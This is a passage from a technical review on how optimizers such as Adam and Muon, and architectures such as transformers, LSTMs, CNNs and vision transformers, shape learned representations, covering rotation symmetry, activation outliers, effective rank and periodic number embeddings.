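An optimizer that takes the steepest step of fixed size under a norm respects the symmetry if multiplying a matrix by Q on the right never changes that norm. This holds for gradient descent, which uses the Frobenius norm, and for Muon, which uses the spectral norm. Adam without its moving averages corresponds to the largest absolute entry, which can change. For example, rotating the row (1, 0) by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71), which reduces the largest entry from 1 to 0.71.

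Singh compared nine optimizers on the matrix-recovery task in which Adam had done poorly, running each three times at the learning rate that gave its best recovery. Four of them respect the symmetry: gradient descent, Muon, a version of Adam with one shared step size, and Shampoo, which rescales gradients along directions it derives from their correlations. The other five were Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion (a related sign-based rule) and Adafactor (a memory-saving relative of Adam). The worst run in the first group had an error of 0.313, lower than the 0.337 of the best run in the second.

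The separation is less clear under other conditions. When Singh chose each optimizer's fastest learning rate instead, Muon recovered the matrix poorly. On larger matrices, Shampoo often did worse than Adam.

Replacing Adam's separate step sizes with a shared one had reduced the error from 0.570 to 0.201, but it both restored the rotation symmetry and removed all differences in step size. To separate these effects, Singh used one step size per row of each matrix, which keeps differences between rows but respects rotations from the right. The error was 0.461, so restoring the symmetry accounted for about 30% of the improvement, and making the step sizes equal across rows accounted for the remaining 70%.

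Restoring the symmetry accounted for a different share, about 60%, of the drop in effective rank, which measures how many directions a matrix uses substantially. The effective rank was 14.5 with Adam, 9.0 with one step size per row, which restores the symmetry, and 5.4 with a single shared step size. The true matrix had rank 3.

Gradient descent from small weights increases a matrix's large singular directions fastest, so it tends to fit the main structure before the details. Adam makes this ordering less pronounced because it gives coordinates with weak gradients relatively large steps. This per-coordinate scaling also breaks the rotation symmetry, so comparing Adam with gradient descent mixes the two effects.

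### Attention heads that start out identical

Attention has the same symmetry, because its scores depend on the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K only through the product W_QᵀW_K. Singh used this symmetry to construct the pairs of transformers that diverged at the first step under Adam. The two networks in a pair started with the same products but differently rotated queries and keys. Each had two layers and four heads, and both learned addition modulo 47 from the same data in the same order.

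By the end of training with Adam, their query–key products differed by 56% in relative Frobenius distance. Rotating the queries and keys does not change this measure, so the heads had learned to compute attention differently. The shared-step version of Adam, like gradient descent, kept the rotated pairs together. Muon's rotated pairs moved apart later in training, but so did pairs that differed only by a tiny perturbation, which suggests numerical instability.

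The separation at the first step is stronger evidence than the final 56%, because small differences can grow over a long training run for many reasons. Still, the rotated networks were harder to combine after training with Adam. In an experiment on text, averaging the weights of two Adam-trained networks increased the loss by 0.052, even after Singh rotated one to match the other as closely as possible. Averaging did not increase the loss for optimizers that respect the symmetry.

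Adam also changed the heads along more directions. The effective rank of the change in the query–key product over training was 17.1 for Adam, 14.2 with a shared step size and 12.3 for SGD. Rotating the finished network would not remove this difference, because it is in the learned computation rather than the orientation of the features.

Smaller steps do not make Adam converge to the gradient descent solution. Singh fitted products of two matrices to incomplete hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at every pixel, and compared methods at the same training loss. As the step size shrank, the shared-step version of Adam approached the gradient descent solution. Ordinary Adam remained roughly 500 to 6,000 times as far from that solution as two gradient descent runs with different step sizes were from each other.

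But an optimizer that respects rotations can still find a poor solution. Another such optimizer that Singh tested had an error of 0.61 on the recovery task, higher than Adam's. Among these optimizers, performance also depends on how fast small singular directions grow relative to large ones. Gradient descent moves each direction in proportion to its singular value in the gradient, while Muon moves them all equally. Muon recovered matrices of exactly rank 3 better than gradient descent, but gradient descent did better once more than about 4% of the matrix's energy (the sum of its squared singular values) lay outside the top three directions.

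### Why rotating Adam changes more than the axes

*Adam or Gauss-Newton?* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) writes the update of many optimizers as a learning rate times UDᵖUᵀg. Here g is the gradient, the columns of U are the axes, D is a diagonal matrix that scales the step along each axis, and p is a power. Replacing Adam with SGD removes the scaling in D. Replacing Adam with SOAP is a better test of the axes' effect because it changes U and keeps the same kind of scaling.

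The two choices still interact, because the choice of axes affects how much per-coordinate scaling helps. Liu and colleagues construct a problem in which curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, is much higher in one direction than in others. The steep direction is spread over many coordinates, so each coordinate on its own has the same curvature. A method that scales steps by each coordinate's curvature therefore behaves like plain gradient descent, but it would adapt well if its axes matched the steep direction.

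Maes and colleagues found that rotating the coordinates in which Adam computes its step can slow training. As in OrthoAdam, they rotated the gradients, let Adam compute its step and rotated the step back, but they varied how many weights each rotation mixed. Mixing all the weights slowed training by 16% for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 96% for a small vision transformer, but had minimal effect on ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

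Rotating all the weights made Adam's averages of squared gradients more similar across coordinates, so its step sizes varied less. This complicates the evidence from OrthoAdam, because outliers could shrink partly because of weaker adaptation, as they did when He, Noci and colleagues raised ε. This objection applies less to SOAP, which reduced outliers while training at least as well as AdamW.

Maes and colleagues also found that rotating the weights into each output neuron separately did not worsen Adam's training, and that rotations based on the singular vectors of each layer's gradient improved it. The stored axes therefore help Adam more than random ones do, but they are not the best available.

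The rotated models of Elhage and colleagues and of Kaul and colleagues had almost no outliers but learned as well as ordinary models, so the outliers themselves do not necessarily help. Unlike the most damaging rotations in Maes and colleagues' experiments, these rotations did not mix weights from different layers. Adam may therefore benefit from treating different parts of the network separately, and the outliers in the residual stream may be a side effect.

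### Outliers in language models trained with Muon

Muon also removes the dependence on axes, because rotating a matrix rotates Muon's update to it in the same way. However, *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that developers typically combine Muon with Adam, which trains parameters such as embeddings and biases.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, show how much this exception matters. They wanted to avoid outliers, which make it hard to store activations as low-precision numbers. They trained models on 100 billion tokens and measured excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian.

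| Training | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 |
| Muon for the embeddings as well | 361 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and two architectural changes | 0.04 |

Using Adam only for the embeddings kept most of the kurtosis. This makes sense because the embeddings are the first vectors in the residual stream, so axis-aligned features there can pass to every later layer.

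One of the architectural changes gave each normalization layer a single scale. The other added a trainable matrix after the embeddings and another before the output, which let the model spread large features over many coordinates. Neither change was enough alone. One left an excess kurtosis of 67 and the other left 703. With both changes, a 1.4-billion-parameter model stayed free of outliers throughout training on a trillion tokens.

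This model used the ordinary softmax, and many of its attention heads still concentrated on particular tokens. Kaul and colleagues had needed a modified softmax to remove outliers, but Park and colleagues' result shows that attention can concentrate without producing them. This fits the view that the softmax enlarges outliers only when another part of training already favours the axes.

*Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) reports results that are harder to reconcile with an explanation based only on coordinate axes. The study trained language models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimizers, including AdamW, Muon, Shampoo and SOAP. It measured outliers by the ratio of the largest to the median absolute activation in a vector, rather than by kurtosis. In the final layer's input, this ratio was lowest for Muon and highest for Shampoo, even though Shampoo's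 updates do not depend on the choice of coordinate axes. Higher learning rates increased the ratio for every optimizer.

These models used RMSNorm, which usually has a separate scale for each coordinate, so the architecture may have favoured the coordinate axes even though Shampoo does not. The measurement also covered only the input to the final layer, whereas He, Noci and colleagues measured the residual stream across layers. The result shows that a rotation-respecting optimizer is not enough to keep outliers small, but it does not show that Shampoo favours the axes.

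Muon has a weaker effect when it is used only for fine-tuning. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon with Adam for fine-tuning language models on eight tasks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four tasks, slightly higher on two and about equal on the other two. Fine-tuning starts from features that already have an orientation, and an optimizer without preferred axes has no built-in tendency to rotate them away from it.

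### Muon and Adam also produce different shapes

Outliers concern orientation, but Muon and Adam also differ in how many directions their representations use. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained models with the same architecture, data and training budget, and tuned the learning rate for each optimizer. They then calculated the effective rank of each layer's activations as

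exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ),

where qᵢ is the share of the i-th squared singular value in the total. If the activations use k directions equally, the result is k. Rotation does not affect it.

| Optimizer | GPT-2, average effective rank | Small vision transformer, average effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 11.1 | 1.9 |
| SGD | not trained | 3.4 |
| Muon | 16.0 | 6.9 |

The effective rank calculation does not subtract the average activation vector, so one large vector common to all images can dominate the result. The vision transformer could therefore have represented its images in more than two dimensions despite an effective rank near 2. Part of the difference between Adam and Muon may also come from this common vector rather than from how the models distinguish images.

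Ruan and colleagues proposed a mechanism for the difference and analysed it in a linear classifier. Its classes fall into groups, as breeds of dog do. Each input has one component shared by its group and another specific to its class. If each group has eight classes and the two components are equally strong, the gradient's singular values at the start of training are three times as large for differences between groups as for differences within them.

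After the first step from zero weights, the ratio of coarse to fine differences in the classifier's scores is 9 to 1 under both gradient descent and Adam without memory. Under Muon it is 3 to 1, because Muon equalizes the singular values of the update. A classifier trained with Muon therefore learns the finer distinctions sooner relative to the coarse ones. Ruan and colleagues proved that Muon has a higher effective rank and a larger average margin than Adam at the same training loss. Muon's average margin is also larger than gradient descent's, except at extremely small losses.

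The trained networks were consistent with this account. Muon performed better on average on corrupted images and text, and its features matched or surpassed those of Adam and SGD on four new image-classification tasks. But SGD had a higher effective rank than Muon in layers 7 to 10 of the vision transformer, so Muon does not use more directions in every layer.

The optimizer also matters when the data symmetry is already built into the architecture. Stupariu and Manolache (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, trained three networks to recognize objects from sets of points in space. One, EGNN, is built so that rotating or moving an object cannot change its predicted class. The other two, PointNet and DGCNN, are built so that reordering the points cannot change the predicted class.

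Over four runs per network, replacing Adam with Muon raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 82.1% for EGNN, from 84.5% to 87.2% for PointNet, and from 87.1% to 89.1% for DGCNN. Muon also gave EGNN's activations a higher effective rank in every layer, about twice as high in the last one. The built-in symmetry was the same under both optimizers, so it did not determine how many directions the activations used.

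The largest curvature of the loss was between 5 and 22 times as high around Muon's solutions as around Adam's, so flatter solutions, a common explanation for better performance on unseen data, do not explain Muon's advantage. That advantage did not extend to every task with built-in symmetry. On molecular graphs, with a network that respects reorderings of the atoms, Muon performed about as well as Adam on one dataset and worse on another. Stupariu and Manolache did not test whether the higher effective rank caused the better accuracy on objects.

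## Controlled pretraining: number representations in language models trained on the same text

Ruan and colleagues showed that Muon and Adam spread a language model's activations over different numbers of directions, but they did not show whether the models arrange any particular content differently. Fu and colleagues studied one kind of content, the whole numbers from 0 to 999, in language models they trained from scratch. Most of these models had about 300 million parameters and were trained on roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. The researchers varied the text, architecture, optimizer and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), usually one at a time. Most runs used the Llama 3 tokenizer, which gives each of these numbers a single token and therefore its own embedding.

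### Periodic peaks and readable remainders

The first measurement looks for patterns that repeat along the number line. If e(n) is the embedding of n and N = 1,000, the Fourier coefficient at frequency ν is

F_ν = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) exp(−2πiνn),

and its squared length is the power at that frequency. If the embeddings share something every ten numbers, the power peaks at ν = 1/10, which corresponds to a period of 10. In the notation for modular addition, this is frequency k = 100 with p = 1,000.

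The second measurement is a linear probe that predicts a number's remainder after division by T. Fu and colleagues scored it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = 100 · (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

A κ of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For T = 10, a κ of 85.4 corresponds to an accuracy of 86.9%.

Every language model examined had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, as did older word embeddings. A simple count of how often each number occurs in the text also had these peaks, presumably because people favour round numbers. A peak in a trained model may therefore reflect little more than word frequency.

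Linear probes can read remainders less often, and how well they do depends on the divisor T. In the best of the controlled models, κ was 96.1 for T = 2, 85.4 for T = 10, 63.5 for T = 5 and 34.9 for T = 4, and near zero for 3, 7 and 9. The score for T = 5 is surprisingly low, because a number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5. Converting the T = 10 probe's answers would give at least 86.9% accuracy for T = 5, but the direct probe reached only about 71%. The embeddings contain the information, but a linear probe for T = 5 must put numbers ending in 2 and 7, for example, into one class, and the arrangement of the embeddings makes that difficult.

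### Why a peak does not guarantee a readout

Fu and colleagues proved that power at period T and its harmonics (the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T) is necessary but not sufficient for a successful probe. The total power at these frequencies, divided by N, equals the average squared distance between the mean embedding of each remainder class and the overall mean. If this power is zero, all the class means coincide.

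The theorem's claim of necessity holds for logistic regression, the linear probe in these experiments, but not for every linear classifier. Suppose three even numbers lie at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and three odd numbers at 1, 1 and −2. Both classes have mean zero, but a cut at zero classifies four of the six numbers correctly. Logistic regression would not produce this cut, because when the classes have equal means and equal sizes, its training loss is lowest when it gives the embeddings zero weight.

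A small version of the paper's construction shows why the power is not sufficient. Place each number from 0 to 9 on a line at

e(n) = 5r + Bm,

where r is the remainder after division by 2 and m is the number of complete pairs below n. With B = 1, the even numbers lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the odd numbers at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, so one cut separates them. With B = 6, the even numbers lie at 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 and the odd numbers at 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29. The classes now alternate, and no single cut classifies more than six of the ten correctly.

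The power at period 2 is 62.5 in both arrangements, because the two class means are 5 apart in each. Even with B = 6, this power clearly exceeds the power at the nearest other frequency, which is about 25. With 1,000 numbers in the same pattern, the best possible accuracy falls to 50.1%. The theorem shows that, for every T, the power can be arbitrarily large while the accuracy of the best linear classifier stays arbitrarily close to chance.

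The example works because the embedding has only one coordinate. If the term Bm lay along a second, perpendicular direction, a probe could recover r perfectly from the first. The trained models have 1,024 coordinates for 1,000 numbers, which is usually enough for a linear probe to fit any labels. Fu and colleagues therefore used cross-validation, in which the probe is trained on nine tenths of the numbers and tested on the rest. A readable remainder is thus one that a probe trained on some numbers can also recover for others.

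### What hides the LSTM's signal

The 12-layer LSTM had more power than the transformer at period 10 and its harmonics, but its probe scores were near chance for every T. The reason is the variation within each remainder class. Along any direction, we can divide the variance of the class means by the variance of the numbers around their own class mean. In the ten-number example, this ratio is 3.1 with B = 1 and 0.09 with B = 6.

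In 1,024 dimensions, the ratio of variance between class means to variance within classes depends on the direction, and a probe can use the direction with the highest ratio. Fourier power measures only the total variance of the class means over all directions, so it does not show whether the means differ along directions in which the number representations also vary widely within each class. In the LSTM, the within-class variance was 8,569 times as large in its widest direction as in its narrowest. With that spread and T = 10, the bounds in Fu and colleagues allow the best ratio to vary by a factor of about 77,000 at the same Fourier power. The LSTM's best ratio was about a hundredth of the transformer's.

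Word frequency shows how this can happen. Multiples of ten are more common on average than other numbers, which separates the class means. But 10 is far more common than 870, and this difference within the class lies along the same direction as the difference between the means. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the frequency counts, and Fu and colleagues suggest that its number embeddings capture little besides frequency.

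Adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced the LSTM's ratio of widest to narrowest within-class variance from 8,569 to 1,048 and raised κ from chance to 85 for T = 2 and 39 for T = 10. A transformer trained with AdamW, the LSTM's optimizer, reached 72.1 for T = 10, so residual connections closed about half of the gap between the LSTM and the transformer for that period. Reducing the LSTM to four layers had no such effect.

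The remaining gap has several possible causes. Outside the embeddings, the LSTM had 101 million parameters and the transformer 189 million. The LSTM also used dropout and apparently no normalization layers.

The experiment also doesn't establish why residual connections help. They may give the embeddings a more direct gradient, one that doesn't have to pass through every recurrent layer. But all these models also use their embeddings as output weights, so even the plain LSTM's embeddings receive one direct gradient.

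Networks can also differ in geometry when a linear probe succeeds equally well on them. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, trained networks to recover two hidden coordinates from a scrambled input. A linear readout recovered the coordinates perfectly with or without weight decay, but the coordinates accounted for 99% of the variance in the network's features with weight decay and 78% without it. Two language models with the same κ could likewise differ in how much of their embedding space the remainders occupy.

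### Architecture and optimizer on the same text

The controlled runs also included Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, two recurrent architectures that, unlike the LSTM, update their memory linearly. The table gives κ for T = 10.

| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not reported | near 0 |

The Fourier spectra of the first three architectures were nearly identical under both optimizers, so comparing peaks would have missed all the differences in the table. Muon gave higher scores than AdamW for the transformer and Gated DeltaNet, but slightly lower ones for Mamba-2. Ruan and colleagues described Muon's tendency to learn fine distinctions early, which could explain the higher scores but not the lower ones for Mamba-2.

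The choice of optimizer must have affected the embeddings mostly indirectly, because AdamW trained them in the Muon runs too, at the same learning rate (0.0003) as in the AdamW runs. Muon updated the weight matrices of the other layers, which changed the gradients that reached the embeddings. Weight decay could not have contributed much, because at the stated settings it would shrink a weight that received no other updates by only about 3% over the AdamW run. In the small networks for modular addition, by contrast, weight decay removed entire frequencies.

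Each score is an average over three random seeds with ten-fold cross-validation. If these seeds apply only to the probe, each score describes a single pretrained model, and Mamba-2's difference of 3.4 points could easily be chance. The transformer's difference of 13.3 points is less likely to be chance, but it may partly reflect how quickly the model learns with each optimizer. Probe accuracy rose smoothly throughout the transformer's training, so a run that had progressed less by the end would have a lower score even if further training would lead to the same geometry.

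Results from published models suggest that these gaps can close. Fu and colleagues tested eight models, including transformers and Mamba models, ranging from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. All scored above 99 for T = 10. The smallest, GPT-2, has fewer parameters than the controlled models, so size alone does not explain the higher scores. Scores were lower for remainders that the last digit doesn't determine. For T = 7, most models were near chance, but DeepSeek-V3, the largest, reached 84.4.

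### Which regularities in the text matter

To find out what in the text makes remainders readable, the researchers kept the transformer and Muon fixed and removed different kinds of information from training.

| Change to training | κ for T = 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers in each separate segment | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers in each segment | 53.0 |
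| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| At most 1 number in each segment | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Number sequences taken from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | near 0 |

The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 barely changed in any of these runs. The random draws in the last row preserved how often each number occurred but destroyed its relation to the surrounding text and to other numbers. The peaks for numbers can evidently form without co-occurrence, whereas Karkada and colleagues derived circular embeddings of months from a translation symmetry in word co-occurrence.

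Readable remainders depend on the link between numbers and the words around them. Taking the number sequences from other documents preserved the usual order of numbers but broke this link, and κ fell to 28.8. A transformer that saw only two tokens of genuine text at a time reached 40.6, so the words next to a number carry much of the relevant information. Word2vec, a classic method that learns embeddings from neighbouring words, reached 29.3 on the same text.

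Numbers also provide information about one another. κ rose from 45.0 when the transformer could see only one number per segment to 77.2 when it could see up to eight. But the researchers made these segments by blocking attention between stretches of text, so segments with fewer numbers usually contained less text too. Shorter windows also contain fewer numbers. The experiments show that wider context helps, but they do not fully separate the effect of other numbers from that of other words.

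When fine-tuned to add six-digit and nine-digit numbers, the original transformer learned much faster than the one trained on random draws. This fits the idea that readable remainders help with arithmetic, but training on random draws also removed all the other information about numbers that text contains.

### Beyond the embedding layer

The controlled comparisons measured only embeddings. Later layers could discard the remainders or make them easier to decode, so a difference between two optimizers in the embeddings may not persist.

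Evidence from published models suggests that periodic structure usually persists. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) fitted probes built from sine waves to every layer of six language models. In most cases the probes identified more than 90% of held-out numbers. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe fitted to one layer also worked well on the others, except the first and last.

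Fu and colleagues probed the middle layers of seven published models on numbers up to 999,999, which occupy two or three tokens. For T = 10, κ was at least 98, but this is a fairly easy test because a number's last token always contains its last digit. For T = 7, where the answer depends on all the digits, the probes performed at chance.

There is also evidence that Llama-3.1-8B uses this structure. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that changing the periodic features in layer 18 to encode a different sum shifted the model's answers towards that sum, even in questions about months and weekdays. But none of these studies compared optimizers or architectures on the same training text, so they cannot show whether the differences between the controlled models persist in later layers.

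### How tokenization can create a symmetry

Ordinary addition has no cycle, but splitting numbers into tokens can introduce one. In 123,700 + 200,600 = 324,300, a tokenizer that groups digits in threes turns each number into two tokens. The last tokens, 700 and 600, add up to 1,300, so the model must write 300 and carry 1. In general, each output token is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000.

The last token receives no carry, so predicting it is exactly modular addition with p = 1,000 and has the same symmetry under cyclic shifts. The same sums lack this symmetry if every number is a single token.

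Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers from scratch on two kinds of addition, with two seeds for each optimizer. In the first kind, the numbers had up to nine digits, which took up to three tokens. Models trained with Muon and AdamW had the same peaks and almost perfect probe scores for T = 2, 5 and 10.

In the second, the numbers had up to three digits and every sum was at most 999, so each number fit in one token and no sum wrapped around. The training data were equally consistent with ordinary addition, addition modulo 1000 and modulo 1111. The networks' peaks varied with the optimizer and the seed, and the probes stayed near chance.

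These networks also differed in whether they had learned to add. With AdamW, one seed eventually generalized to unseen sums, while the other did not even fit all the training sums. Some of the variation in geometry may therefore come from comparing a network that learned the task with one that didn't.

The nine-digit and three-digit tasks differ in more than their tokenization. A closer comparison used six-digit addition throughout and changed only the tokenizer. Three-digit tokens led to the expected peaks and readable remainders, while six-digit tokens led to neither. But giving each six-digit number its own token takes a vocabulary of about a million, so the network sees each number much less often.

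Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated the effects of input and output tokens. They trained small transformers on three-digit addition, with ten seeds per setting, and wrote the inputs and the answers either digit by digit or as single tokens. How reliably the networks learned depended mostly on the answer format. Networks that produced answers digit by digit, units first, learned reliably with either input format, while those that produced whole numbers did not.

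The output format also affected the residual stream. Just before the answer, a linear probe could read only the units digit in networks that wrote one digit at a time. In networks that wrote whole numbers, the probe could read all three digits by the last layer. This suggests that tokenization matters in Fu and colleagues' experiments mainly because it determines what the network must predict in one step.

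The addition experiments suggest that the more a task constrains the solution, the less the solution depends on inductive bias. Multi-token sums led to the same geometry under both optimizers. On ordinary text, which rewards knowledge of the last digit only indirectly, the transformer's results differed by 13 points between Muon and AdamW. With single-token sums, even changing the random seed changed the geometry. Two seeds per optimizer are enough to show that the geometry can vary but not to estimate how often it does.

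Training on a cyclic task does not always make remainders readable, though. When Fu and colleagues trained networks on six-digit sums in other bases, base 15 gave almost perfect probes for T = 3, 5 and 15, but in base 16 the probes stayed at chance and the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies. They attribute this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, because 10 and 15 split into coprime factors and 16 does not. But prime moduli such as 59 and 113 do not split either, and small networks still learn circles for them. The base-16 networks may have learned circles too, but with odd frequencies, on which a linear probe cannot separate even numbers from odd ones.

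## Comparisons of trained systems: convolutional networks and vision transformers

Fu and colleagues trained their own language models, so they could change one component at a time. Vision research more often compares two kinds of already trained networks. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) have locality and translation symmetry built into their layers, while vision transformers (ViTs) must learn most of both from images. Because both recognize objects in photographs, comparing them seems a natural way to test what an architecture adds to the translation symmetry of images.

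### What each architecture builds in

A convolutional layer computes its output at a pixel from a small window around it:

output(q) = Σ_δ W_δ · input(q + δ),

where q is the pixel's position and δ runs over the K × K displacements in the window. The weights W_δ are the same at every q, so if the image moves three pixels to the right, the output does too, except near the border. ResNets, the CNNs in most of the comparisons below, also have skip connections, another name for residual connections.

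*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the original ViT, which cuts an image into square patches. A 224 × 224 image contains 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and the same linear map turns each patch's 768 colour values into a vector. The network then adds a position code, a learned vector for each of the 196 positions. The attention layers can pass information between any two patches. An additional vector, the class token, passes through the same layers and is used for the final classification.

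The position codes start out random and contain no information about which patches are neighbours. If someone scrambled the 196 patches of every image in the same way, reordering the position codes would compensate exactly, and the reordered codes are just as likely a starting point. By the invariance argument, a ViT would on average learn the scrambled images as well as the intact ones. The same holds for a fixed scrambling of the 768 values within every patch. A CNN cannot compensate in this way, because its windows would cover unrelated pixels.

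Training recovers much of the patches' layout. In the trained ViT, nearby patches have similar position codes, and so do patches in the same row or column. Two-dimensional codes brought no improvement. In a table from the paper, reproduced in ml-beyond's *vision transformer vit*, a linear classifier fitted to five images per class reached 64.2% accuracy with ordinary learned codes, 64.0% with two-dimensional codes and 61.4% with no codes. Without codes, the network receives the patches as an unordered collection.

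### Attention can perform convolution

Two theorems show that attention can compute a convolution when it uses relative position codes, which depend only on the displacement between two positions. If a ViT with such codes learns different features from a CNN, the cause is therefore not an inability to compute convolutions.

*On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers* (Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi, 2019) proves that K² attention heads can express any K × K convolution when every pixel has its own vector. Each head selects one displacement Δ and gives the pixel at displacement δ the score −α‖δ − Δ‖². With α = 5, about 97% of the head's attention falls on the selected pixel, and a larger α brings this share arbitrarily close to 100%. The head thus copies that pixel and multiplies it by the head's own weight matrix, which serves as the convolution's W_δ for that displacement.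 Adding up the heads' outputs gives the convolution.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* that an attention layer that takes patches as input can perform any convolution with nine heads if the window is less than two patches wide. The window around any pixel then reaches only into the pixel's own patch and its eight neighbours. With eight heads or fewer, some convolutions are impossible. The construction needs an attention term that depends only on position, so it does not cover the original ViT, which mixes position codes with the content of the patches. It also assumes that each head is as wide as the whole representation, whereas ViTs usually divide the width among the heads.

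Attention heads can learn patterns similar to convolution during training. Cordonnier and colleagues trained networks with six attention layers and nine heads per layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each head initially attended to a position at a random offset from the pixel being computed. After training, many heads, especially in the early layers, attended to positions that formed a grid around that pixel. When attention depended only on position, the network reached 93.8% accuracy, the same as a small ResNet. A more flexible learned position code gave 91.8%, and adding attention to content reduced accuracy to 87.1%, probably because the additional parameters made the network harder to train.

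Starting weights also matter. Li, Chen and colleagues trained a network with convolutions in place of attention, then converted the convolutions to attention and continued training on the same images. With little data, this worked much better than starting the ViT from random weights. *Transformed CNNs* (2021) also recasts pretrained convolutions as attention. In the other direction, *Attentive Convolution* (2025) replaces attention with a convolution that has two of its properties, weights that depend on the content and competition between positions.

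When both architectures can express the same operation but learn different features, the difference reflects what training favours. In a simpler case, linear convolutional networks can represent the same functions as fully connected linear networks but learn solutions with fewer frequencies.

### First-layer filters

The first convolutional layer of a trained CNN typically contains some colour filters and oriented edge filters, which are small striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular angle. The first layer of a ViT is also a convolution, but it moves by a whole patch at a time. Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported that the main components of its learned filters resemble basic patterns for describing the fine structure within a patch.

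Tutorials such as *Primers • Vision Transformer (ViT)* show these patterns next to individual filters from AlexNet, an early CNN, but the patterns are principal components of all the ViT's filters together. If the ViT's filters are the columns of a matrix E, the components depend only on EEᵀ, apart from the subtraction of the mean filter. Rotating the output coordinates leaves EEᵀ unchanged, so the same components could come from filters that each detect one edge or from filters that each mix many patterns.

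One reason to expect more orderly individual filters in a CNN is that a ReLU usually follows the first layer and encourages features to align with the axes. A ViT's patch vectors instead enter the residual stream. Adam could still favour the axes there, but one cannot tell from the published components whether it does.

Edge-like patterns in both architectures are only weak evidence that the networks work alike. According to *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, the weights of early layers contain limited information about the statistics of natural images, and a network can learn these weights from synthetic transformations instead of a large dataset. Differences that depend on architecture may therefore be easier to find in later layers.

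### Similarity between whole layers

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) published an influential early comparison of those layers, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* They studied two ResNets and four ViTs, trained mostly on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million images. They mainly used CKA, the similarity index that ignores rotations.

In the ViTs, early and late layers had similar representations. In the ResNets, layers within a stage were very similar, but early and late stages were less so. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT's. The last third of the ViT's layers did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet, probably because these layers mainly process the class token.

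Part of the explanation is that a ViT can combine distant parts of an image from its first layer. Raghu and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers attended to nearby patches and others to the whole image. They then compared groups of heads from the first block with the lower layers of a ResNet. The farther a group's attention reached, the less its output resembled the ResNet's features.

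Skip connections explain much of the uniformity. When a layer adds a short vector to a long one, the result points in almost the same direction as the long one, so CKA between the two stages stays high. The vectors on the skip connections were longer relative to the layers' contributions in ViTs than in ResNets. Raghu and colleagues also trained ViTs without skip connections in one block. Layers before that block then had little similarity to layers after it, and removing the connections from a middle block lowered accuracy by 4%. Only the skip connections changed, so this is good evidence that a ViT's uniform layers depend on them. However, linear CKA gives the most weight to the directions with the largest variance, so a few strong directions could make layers look alike even if the rest of their features differ.

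Some apparent effects of architecture depended on the amount of data. When the two largest ViTs were trained only on ImageNet, with 1.3 million images, their early layers did not learn to attend locally, and the models performed much worse. The ViTs did learn this locality from the larger JFT-300M dataset, whereas CNNs have it by construction. Training on 3% of JFT-300M gave lower-layer representations similar to those learned from the full dataset, but the higher layers needed far more data.

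The method of classification also affected how well the vectors preserved location. In the last layers of a standard ViT, the vector for each patch still closely matched that patch of the image, while a ResNet's vectors matched broad areas. But ResNets classify from the average over all positions, and the standard ViT classifies from the class token. When Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT to classify from the average, it also lost much of this localization. The difference was therefore due in large part to the method of classification rather than to attention, although the averaging ViT also had a lower learning rate.

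### Features that several models share

More recent work uses sparse autoencoders to compare individual features. These networks rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) labelled about 6,600 such features in three vision transformers. Many detected edges, curves and simple textures, as features in CNNs do, while others responded to particular positions in the image, which the study attributes to position codes. The dictionary features were also easier to interpret than single neurons, as one would expect if features do not line up with the neuron axes.

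Labels can also show how deep in a network each kind of feature appears. In *From Colors to Classes* (2025), colours dominated the early layers of both ResNet-50 and the ViTs, and objects dominated the late ones. In the middle layers, ResNet-50 had more neurons for textures and patterns, while the ViTs had more for objects and natural elements. The shared progression does not require convolution, because nothing in a ViT forces it to process colours before objects.

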